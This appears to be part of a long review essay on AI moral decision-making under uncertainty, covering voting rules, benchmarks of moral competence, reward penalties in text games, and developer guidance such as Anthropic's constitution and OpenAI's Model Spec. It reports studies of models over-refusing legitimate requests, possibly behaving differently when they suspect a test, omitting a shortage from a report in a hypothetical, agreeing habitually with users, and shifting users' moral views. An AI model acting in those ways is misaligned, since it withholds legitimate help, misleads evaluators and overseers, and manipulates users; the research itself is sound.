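Variance voting went wrong when the researchers added a button that would harm a huge number of people. Pressing it scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so neither theory would ever favor it, but its presence still changed other decisions. Suppose a trolley will hit ten people, and the agent's only options besides the button are to do nothing or divert the trolley toward one person. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With the button,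 that threshold rises to about 0.77 if the variance is calculated from this decision alone. The −300 increases utilitarianism's variance so much that, once its scores are scaled, the difference between one victim and ten has little weight. The button did not affect Nash voting.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why a perfect rule is hard to find. With at least three options, no deterministic, non-dictatorial voting rule can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting respects unanimous preferences, and they suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but does not respect unanimous preferences. Deleting the button from the list would solve this case, but they see no obvious way to do so in general.

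Designers can also change their agents' credences without retraining. The network receives the credences as an input, and the researchers vary them widely during training, so it learns to act under many mixtures. For variance voting, a second network learns to predict how each theory's variance changes with the credences, since different credences can change the agent's policy and therefore the situations it encounters. A designer who becomes more confident in deontology can enter a new number, but the agent doesn't revise its credences itself.

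### Should credences depend on the act?

Szabo and Modgil argue that a fixed credence in each moral theory is too crude, because a theory may be reliable about one act and unreliable about another. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital must choose between saving a patient in the right room and saving insulin in the left. Only the insulin's value depends on the robot's unreliable forecast of a blockade, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism for the left room alone.

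Suppose the starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. The robot rates each theory's reliability on each act from just above 0 to 1. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room, and every other rating is 1. One method multiplies credence by reliability, which gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the left room, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1. A more cautious method takes the smaller of credence and reliability, which gives 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. Both methods leave the credences for the right room at 0.6 and 0.4.

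If utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and deontology scores them 0 and 3, the cautious method gives them 0.2 and 1.2, so the robot saves the patient in the right room. The original credences give 0.6 and 1.2, which lead to the same choice.

In the second case, the adjustment does change the robot's choice. The robot now divides its credence between act utilitarianism, in which the rightness of every act depends on its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, in which useful rules apply where they exist and consequences decide where they don't. A rule about saving lives covers the patient but not the insulin, so the two-level theory is fully reliable only about the right-hand room. All the other reliabilities are 0.1, and the robot multiplies by these reliabilities.

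| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one act above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their methods can violate this principle when combined with expected choiceworthiness.

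They argue that the violation is not a problem, because it is a form of Simpson's paradox. In their account of the best-known case, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments. The left room scores higher under each theory, but most of its weight falls on the theory under which both rooms score low.

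The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but that doesn't show that the robot's choice is reasonable. The Berkeley weights record where people actually applied. The robot's weights are supposed to indicate which theory is right, and that can't depend on which door the robot goes through. The left room is better whether act utilitarianism or the two-level theory is right. The robot should follow its theories when they agree, for the same reason that someone checking whether Berkeley's departments favored men should look at each department separately.

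The violation also depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the left room gets 1 and the right room gets 0. The left room still scores one point higher, but the robot now goes left. If the credences were the same for both acts, such a shift could never change the ranking. Szabo and Modgil would need to justify using 4 and 3 rather than 1 and 0.

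Their worry about the forecast is reasonable, but it can be handled as uncertainty about the facts. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the blockade will last, and that saving the insulin scores 0 on both theories if it ends. The left room's scores then fall from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the left room gets 1.1 and the right room 1.2. The robot still saves the patient, but now the two-level theory agrees with that choice and the Pareto principle holds.

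Some of their other examples concern the theory itself more than the facts. A rule that bans vehicles from a park was written without ambulances in mind, so the robot should trust the rule less in an emergency. It can do that by lowering its credence in the rule for the whole decision, which doesn't lead to the paradox.

### Can language models supply the numbers?

All these rules need a score from each theory for each act, and outside toy examples nobody has written these scores down. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) tried to get them from three copies of a small language model, each trained on a different part of ETHICS (utilitarianism, deontology or virtue). They gave the three theories equal credence because philosophers in a survey were split fairly evenly between consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

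The combined system agreed with the labels on 82.3% of the short commonsense scenarios, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the three models separately. Averaging several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy whatever they are predicting, so this is weak evidence that the system handles moral uncertainty well. The scores are also only loosely connected to the theories. The utilitarianism part of ETHICS is about pleasantness. The "virtue" model picks the character trait that best fits an act from a list of 695 and scores the act by how positive that word is. The "deontology" model gives the probability that an act is permissible, but a white lie can be almost certainly wrong without being seriously wrong. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that a probability does not measure choiceworthiness.

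Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, prompted GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, to rate each possible move from five outlooks: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. They used a formula to combine the ratings into a reward for an agent that had already learned its main task, and penalized the agent for straying too far from what it had learned. In one test, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic.

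The robot learned to treat the babies almost perfectly, but a handwritten reward worked even better. In the driving test, the handwritten reward led the car to rescue the most grandmothers, but with many collisions and lane changes. The language model's ratings led to a better balance, though the car still crashed more often than it had before the moral training. Some mistakes had nothing to do with ethics. GPT-4o mini sometimes recognized that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but still recommended going right to reach the milk, even though going up was just as short. The larger GPT-4o reasoned better about a similar case.

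The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to an outlook that conflicts with the others. A thermometer that disagrees with the rest is probably broken, but a lone moral objection may be correct. The method can therefore give too little weight to a single outlook, which is the opposite fault to fanaticism. Yaacov adds that the moral ratings affect only how the agent pursues its goal, not whether it should pursue it.

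Neither system prompts a language model to estimate how likely each theory is to be true. When Dubey and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to act as a "moral agent" without specifying an outlook, the robot woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones, behavior very different from that under any of the five outlooks. So the model's default answers did not look like a mixture of the five. A designer could easily get percentages for the theories by prompting a model, but before using them as credences would have to check that they stay about the same when the prompt is reworded.

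### Are shares of the public credences?

Designers tend to base credences on people's beliefs or choices. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of those affected. Szabo and Modgil use the proportion of people who endorse each theory, and Martinho and colleagues used the sizes of the groups they inferred from commuters' choices. MacAskill and colleagues mostly set aside the question of what credences a person ought to have.

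Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, accept that disagreement among reasonable people is a good reason to be unsure. It doesn't follow that the degree of uncertainty should match the split in opinion. The usual argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, which generalizes the earlier calculation about independent judges who are each right more often than not. If those conditions held, 60% support for a theory in a large survey would justify a credence close to 1, not 0.6. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the conditions rarely hold, that the theorem could also justify letting only experts vote, and that it assumes there is a correct answer to vote on.

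Another justification for using shares is that people who have to live with a system should have a say in how it behaves. Steingrüber and Baum explain that democratic approaches try to supply a political justification where nobody can prove which values are correct. On this view, the shares are voting weights, which can be fair even if they don't represent anyone's degree of belief.

The two interpretations support different rules. If 0.2 is the probability that theory B is true, the first act has a one-in-five chance of being a serious mistake, and the size of that mistake should count. But if 0.2 is the share of the public that holds theory B, counting the size lets a fifth of the people overrule the rest because their theory uses larger numbers. Szabo and colleagues object to fanaticism partly on these democratic grounds, and variance voting or a median then looks more attractive. A designer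 who puts survey shares into the formula for expected choiceworthiness is using voting weights in a rule meant for probabilities.

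## How can one test whether a model's moral judgement is any good?

Every rule for acting under moral uncertainty depends on the quality of the judgments it uses. Most researchers evaluate a model's moral judgment by counting how often it matches people's verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 tested verdicts and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference answer.

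A model can give the expected verdict for bad reasons, so a match is weak evidence of good judgement. The model may be imitating people, mistakes included. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this to arithmetic, where a program that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their errors, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. A model may also rely on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer, as Delphi probably did when it approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". Or it may remember the test cases, since 66 of the 69 papers in the survey used a fixed set, which newer models may have read during training.

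Asking people to rate a model's advice is not enough to test its moral judgement. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. Raters can tell whether advice sounds sensible, but not whether the model would change it if a crucial fact changed.

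### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues published a plan in *Nature* for better tests. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. They think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, where it will meet many cases that nobody has tested.

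Haas and colleagues describe several obstacles to testing for competence. Models' training data includes most of the moral tests written for people, along with commentary on the answers. Models' answers can also change with the format of a question, as the rewording experiments showed. Which details are morally relevant depends on context. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, norms differ between cultures, and better test design cannot remove those differences. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures.

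To address the first obstacle, they propose adversarial tests that use new cases to catch a model guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination that produces very unusual family relationships. A model that matched this to the nearest familiar case might wrongly object to it as incest.

They also want tests that provide positive evidence of competence. Researchers would write a case with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and check that the verdict responds only to the relevant ones. A model would have to change its verdict when it should as well as keep it when it should, because one that never changed its verdict would ignore a relevant detail, such as a surprise party, along with an irrelevant one, such as the day being Monday. The test is most convincing when nobody disputes whether the details are relevant, as people do with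 family ties.

### Five parts of a moral judgment

Kilov and colleagues divided moral judgment into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and noticing what further information would help. Only 3 of the 69 surveyed papers cover the last task. A model that always gives a verdict can score well on a benchmark and still be a bad adviser, since real requests for advice often leave out something important.

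Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. In each comparison, a rater saw two answers to the same case and chose the better one on each task. A second experiment used 12 new cases, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details included. The table lists the models that differed significantly from the public.

| Task | Published cases | New cases |
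|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
| Noticing missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

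The differences are moderate, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. They estimated a score for each model relative to the public, and the logistic formula converts that score into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer. GPT-4o's best score on the published cases was 0.33, which gives a 58% chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst score on the new cases was −0.35, which gives 41%.

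The human answers were also better than average, because four to six people answered each published case and the researchers used only the best answer in the comparison. They chose the public's answers to the new cases in the same way. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less significant. It may also help explain why professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment.

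The drop between experiments has several possible causes. The new cases could not have been in the training data, they contained more distractions, and a different group of raters judged the answers. Kilov and colleagues can't say how much each contributed.

A larger experiment suggests that newer models handle distractions well. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that his group generated 1,000 cases and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. The group then added irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat transcript. The strong models still listed much the same features, but a model with only 0.5 billion parameters did not.

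This is good evidence of stability, but a model that overlooked the same consideration both times would also pass. Lazar, who also worked on the first study, accepts that the test may not be sensitive enough. He adds that anyone who reduces a real situation to 500 words has already largely decided what matters.

### Grading the reasoning

Another approach is to have experts write down what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,000 scenarios. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

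For each scenario, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria cover identifying considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how considerations bear on one another, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. Each has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model decides whether an answer meets each one. As the paper describes the scale, the score amounts to

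100 × (weight of good points made + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight.

If the weights are +3, +2 and −3, an answer that makes the first point, misses the second and avoids the third scores 100 × 6/8 = 75.

In MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models met 77.5% of the standard for avoiding harm but only 41.5% of the standard for explaining how considerations fit together. The low score matters more than the high one, because a model can avoid harmful advice by saying little.

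Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the overall scores make models look worse than they are. An essay can't mention everything, so they asked models to write criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 scenarios, the criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the experts' content.

They also found that many of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The changes affected 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. The table shows five of them.

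| | Original criteria | Reworded criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

The low original scores were therefore partly due to the wording. But more general criteria are easier to meet, so some rise in scores was inevitable. Zhu and Lazar also note that the experts' versions often required an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. If the rewording removed such requirements, it made the test easier where the models had been weakest.

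Neither version separates strong models from weak ones very well. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored within a point of GPT-5.4 on both. Mistral 7B, from 2023, wrote lists that covered 85.7% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models know the relevant considerations. It could also mean that a list of generic points, such as the effects on everyone involved, would match most of what the experts wrote.

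The benchmark does detect large differences in quality. When experts deliberately wrote poor, average and good answers to 30 scenarios, the scores differed significantly. A score of 70 is not obviously poor compared with the experts' good answers. Two sets of these, which argued for opposite conclusions, averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If these are fractions of 100, all the models above did better than the experts. But the printed formula seems to run from −1 to 1, which would make 0.53 about 77 out of 100, slightly above the best model.

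### Whose standards?

The two sets of good answers show that the criteria don't simply reward one side of a dilemma. But the criteria can still reflect the experts' morality, because the experts decide which considerations to include and how much each should count. An expert who sees family loyalty as a weak reason might give it a weight of 1 or leave it out, and an answer that relied on it would earn little credit. About 83% of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and a second reviewer from the same group may overlook the same considerations.

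Having models write the criteria would not remove this problem. Zhu and Lazar found 2.26 times as many considerations unique to the models' lists as unique to the experts'. Many of the models' additions concern the form of an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points counted as unique, and its own lists had by far the highest ratio of model-only to expert-only points, at 4.44.

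*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives another reason to be careful with models as judges. It counts thinking of options that the question leaves out as part of good judgment. Suppose you have to choose between reporting a colleague's fraud and staying silent. You could compromise by giving the colleague two days to confess, or reframe the problem, for example by asking the company to check everyone's accounts.

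The MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options and two alternatives, a compromise and a reframed option. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and 15 models chose either alternative over the original options.

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
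| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |

The two columns involve different dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't prove that authorship made the difference. But people chose the alternatives at almost the same rate in both, which suggests that GPT-5's options were not much better by human standards. The models seem to favor something in GPT-5's options. GPT-5 recognizing its own work is probably not the only reason, because the gap was nearly as large for the other models.

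In separate comparisons, evaluators generally preferred alternatives by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to those written by people, though better-constructed alternatives tended to be less practical. So models can suggest good options, but a model used as a judge may favor answers that resemble its own. MoReBench limits this risk by asking its judge narrow yes-or-no questions about content, and the judge agreed fairly well with human experts.

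### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether people and models that give the same verdict also give similar reasons. Three people labeled each of 500 items from ETHICS and gave their reasons, and the models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%.

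For acts judged wrong, people and models could select from ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both annotators chose by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and justice, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The other two questions in the table allowed only one answer, so their figures show how often two annotators agreed.

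| | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main reason an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Models gave different grounds from people, but people also differed a good deal from one another. On everyday acts, replacing one of two people with a model lowered the overlap in their grounds only from 0.42 to 0.35. The last column also includes weaker open models, so the leading models may be closer to people than that column shows. The similarity among the leading models is the more distinctive finding. If millions of users get advice from them, that advice may appeal to a narrower range of reasons than advice from the same number of people would.

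Machidon and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdicts. The same objection applies to MoReBench, even when it grades a model's private reasoning, which for closed models is often available only as a summary. These scores show that a model can produce good moral reasons, which is necessary for competence but not enough to establish it.

One way to test whether a reason influences a model's moral judgement is to vary the reason's strength. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which something good or bad increases at each step. If a model takes into account how many people a policy helps, it should choose the policy over a fixed alternative more often as that number rises. An untuned base model scored 10% on this test, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

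Part of the shortfall could be due to chance, since each figure came from only 20 comparisons. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighboring statements were 50% and 55%, the measured rates would come out in the wrong order about a third of the time. A fair assessment would compare each model with a simulated one that is perfectly coherent but answers with the same amount of randomness.

### From judgment to action

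A model could reason well about a case and still act badly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examines the point at which models begin to differ from people. The researchers described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. They asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, whether this patient was responsible for the behavior, the illness and losing the kidney, and then who should get it.

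Models and people rated responsibility for the behavior nearly identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the patient who had not contributed to the illness, while models usually chose to allocate it at random. Letting a model reason at length generally moved its responsibility ratings closer to people's, but if anything made random allocation more common.

The models also said that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney according to past behavior, and their choice follows from that view. Many doctors likewise think that a smoker is responsible for smoking and should still get the same treatment as anyone else. The models therefore disagree with most people about whether blame should affect medical care, but the experiment gives little evidence that they ignore their own principles. A researcher would have predicted their choices wrongly from their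 answers about responsibility alone, but much better with their answers about fairness as well.

The preference for chance may also depend on the wording. In the earlier kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely flipped a coin, even though the patients' differences included drinking habits. The new scenarios describe one patient as getting the treatment "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute", which may lead a model to associate the choice with discrimination.

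There is also older evidence of a gap between models' values and their choices. MINT Lab reports that in 2024 Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. Answers to the first explained only 1 to 10% of the variation in answers to the second, compared with 17 to 38% for people. But this comparison is unfair if the researchers treated repeated answers from one model as separate respondents. People differ in their values, which can help explain why they judge cases differently, while a model's repeated answers may differ only by chance.

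All of these experiments compare one kind of answer with another. Requests for practical help come closer to testing behavior, because the model must help or refuse. Lazar's group collected requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and added requests that a model should refuse. GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok seldom refused either. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Asking each model separately whether the rule deserved to be obeyed would show whether the poor results came from bad judgment or from a failure to act on good judgment.

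### Does a model behave differently when it suspects a test?

Many moral tests are easy to recognize because they pose questions that real users rarely ask, such as which of two strangers should get a kidney. More than half of the papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used artificial dilemmas. If a model picks up signs of a test, it may produce the answer an examiner would probably approve of. Its score would then show that it can identify good behavior, but not that it would behave that way in ordinary use. Lazar expects this problem to complicate his group's plan to test whether models would help people evade the orders of clearly illegitimate regimes.

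A model can't recall the answers to new cases, but it can still recognize them as a test. Lazar suggests using records of real work by AI agents in which something morally important is known to have happened. People could identify the relevant facts with the help of other models, and researchers could then check whether a model reading the record alone finds them. This would test whether a model notices what matters, but not how it would respond.

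Researchers could test behavior by presenting the same conflict once as an explicit dilemma and once as a detail in an ordinary task. For example, a model preparing a hospital's monthly report might be given figures that hide a shortage of medicine. If its answer to the dilemma is that the hospital should disclose the shortage, but it leaves the shortage out of the report, its score on explicit dilemmas is a poor guide to its conduct. The difference could arise because the model suspected a test or because it failed to notice the shortage, so the researchers would also have to ask it afterwards what it had seen in the figures.

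## What are these moral representations used for?

A score for an act's wrongness has no effect until someone connects it to a decision. Engineers can do this directly, by subtracting a penalty from the value a machine gives to a harmful act, or indirectly, by training a chatbot that many people then ask for advice. The direct method is easier to measure.

### Penalizing harm in a game

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried the direct method on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The player types short commands and earns points for solving puzzles. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

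To measure an agent's conduct, a team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally important events. They labeled each event as good or bad, noted whether it affects the player or others, and rated its seriousness from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the ratings for the harm it does to others in one session.

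The agent uses one language model to propose commands and another network to estimate Q(c, a), the points that command a will eventually lead to in situation c. Hendrycks and colleagues added a third network, a RoBERTa model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and returns a score f(a) for how immoral the act is. The agent then uses the adjusted value

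Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which is large enough to ban nearly every act the classifier flags.

| | Immorality score | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in proportion to f(a) | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty above a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
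| Penalty based on the students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The threshold penalty lowered the immorality score by 39% and hardly slowed the agent's progress. The score fell in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, which don't match its tables.) Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average reduction. Across the other 23 games, the score fell by about a quarter.

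The last row shows that the penalty works well and that the classifier was the weak part. The classifier answered only 63.4% of a hard set of ETHICS questions correctly. Its input was also limited to the command, so "I take the lamp" would get the same score whoever owned the lamp.

The second row shows that using a network's uncertainty can give worse results. A penalty proportional to f(a) preserves the classifier's uncertainty, while a threshold discards it, yet the threshold did better on both measures. Suppose two harmless commands are worth 3 and 2 points, and the classifier scores them 0.2 and 0.05. The proportional penalty subtracts 2 and 0.5, leaving 1 and 1.5, so the agent picks the less useful command. A threshold of 0.5 would leave both values unchanged. The small differences in the classifier's scores were mostly noise, not evidence that some acts were morally borderline.

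These agents all averaged less than 4% of the available points, so they rarely reached the harder choices later in the games. The expert walkthroughs finish every game with few unnecessary harms, but their average immorality score is still 14.12. An agent good enough to finish would therefore have to weigh some harms against its goal, which a near-total ban doesn't allow.

Later researchers have used general language models in place of a trained classifier, as Dubey and colleagues did with their milk-fetching robot.

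### Written guidance for chatbots

Chatbots are used in too many situations for developers to write a reward for each one. Developers instead write long documents about how a model should behave, including on moral questions people disagree about, and train the model to follow them. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to produce training data and rank the model's responses.

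In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but think rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. Training a model on a narrow rule can also change its behavior more broadly. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They therefore reserve absolute rules for a few cases, such as serious help with a biological weapon.

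Anthropic wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement skillfully, and writes that good values are not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic is also uncertain whether training has given Claude good values at all, so for now it ranks support for human oversight above ethics. Claude should not undermine people's ability to stop or correct it, even when it is confident that ethics requires otherwise. A model with flawed values could be just as confident as one with good values, so people can't use its confidence to decide whether to trust it.

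OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and calls for good judgment where instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that it can take a side when asked. But it should not guess which side a user wants to hear.

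The Spec also limits how far a model should act on its own idea of what is good for someone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

In the case of the dying mother, a model following this guidance would probably describe the considerations on each side, and argue from a particular religious or philosophical view only if the user asked. But "objective" is still hard to interpret for a moral question. A reply could report how the public is divided, give the best argument for each side, or explain which arguments philosophers find stronger, and these could leave the user with very different impressions.

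Mowshowitz sees the two companies diverging, with OpenAI relying on principles of action and Anthropic on character. The practical difference may be smaller, since both want models to use judgment where instructions run out, keep some firm limits, and don't let a model's moral conclusions override human oversight. His more serious criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The ETHICS dataset doesn't teach this either.

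Published guidance is evidence of how developers want their models to behave, but the models may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. Some of the guidance also assumes abilities that models may lack. A model can be truthful about its uncertainty only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the models that Dillion and colleagues tested were poor at this.

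Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model to identify the values Claude expressed in several hundred thousand anonymized user conversations. It found more than 3,000, and the most common were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude supported users' values far more often than it resisted them, with strong resistance in about 3% of the conversations. Most people ask for help with harmless things, so this support could reflect good judgment, but it could also reflect a habit of agreeing, and counting expressed values can't show which.

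### Do people take on a model's moral outlook?

A chatbot's moral views matter more if its users come to share them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, again alone.

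Ten of the dilemmas set the two theories against each other, because a harmful act would bring about a greater good. In the other ten, the harm brings too little benefit, so both theories reject it. Comparing the two sets gives separate scores for the two outlooks. In the standard version of this method, if someone rejects the harm in a share r₁ of the cases where the theories agree and r₂ of the cases where they conflict, then

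U = r₁ − r₂ and D = r₂ / (1 − U),

where U is the utilitarian score and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten agreeing cases and six of the ten conflicting ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. If that person later rejects the harm in only three of the conflicting cases, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75. The method can't score someone whose U is 1, because the formula for D would divide by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude such people.

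The table gives the average scores for the outlook each version argued for. The researchers' scale differs from the raw U and D above. Before the discussions, the standard deviation among people was about 0.8.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological version | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian version | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

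Both groups moved by about one standard deviation, a large change for roughly two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the utilitarian shift lasts better, because only the deontological score fell significantly between the second and third tests. But the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support that conclusion without a direct comparison.

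They also interpret the lasting change as people adopting the model's principles. That is possible, but the third test used the same 20 dilemmas people had discussed. Participants might have remembered a good argument about a dilemma, or just the verdict, without changing their general outlook. Giving them new dilemmas would test whether they had adopted the principles.

In the second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the versions or judged them alone. They then rated new material, which consisted of 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and legal euthanasia. The deontological version raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores tended to support the policies less. Through those scores, the version had an estimated negative effect on people's agreement with ten of the policies and on their willingness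 to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian version had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

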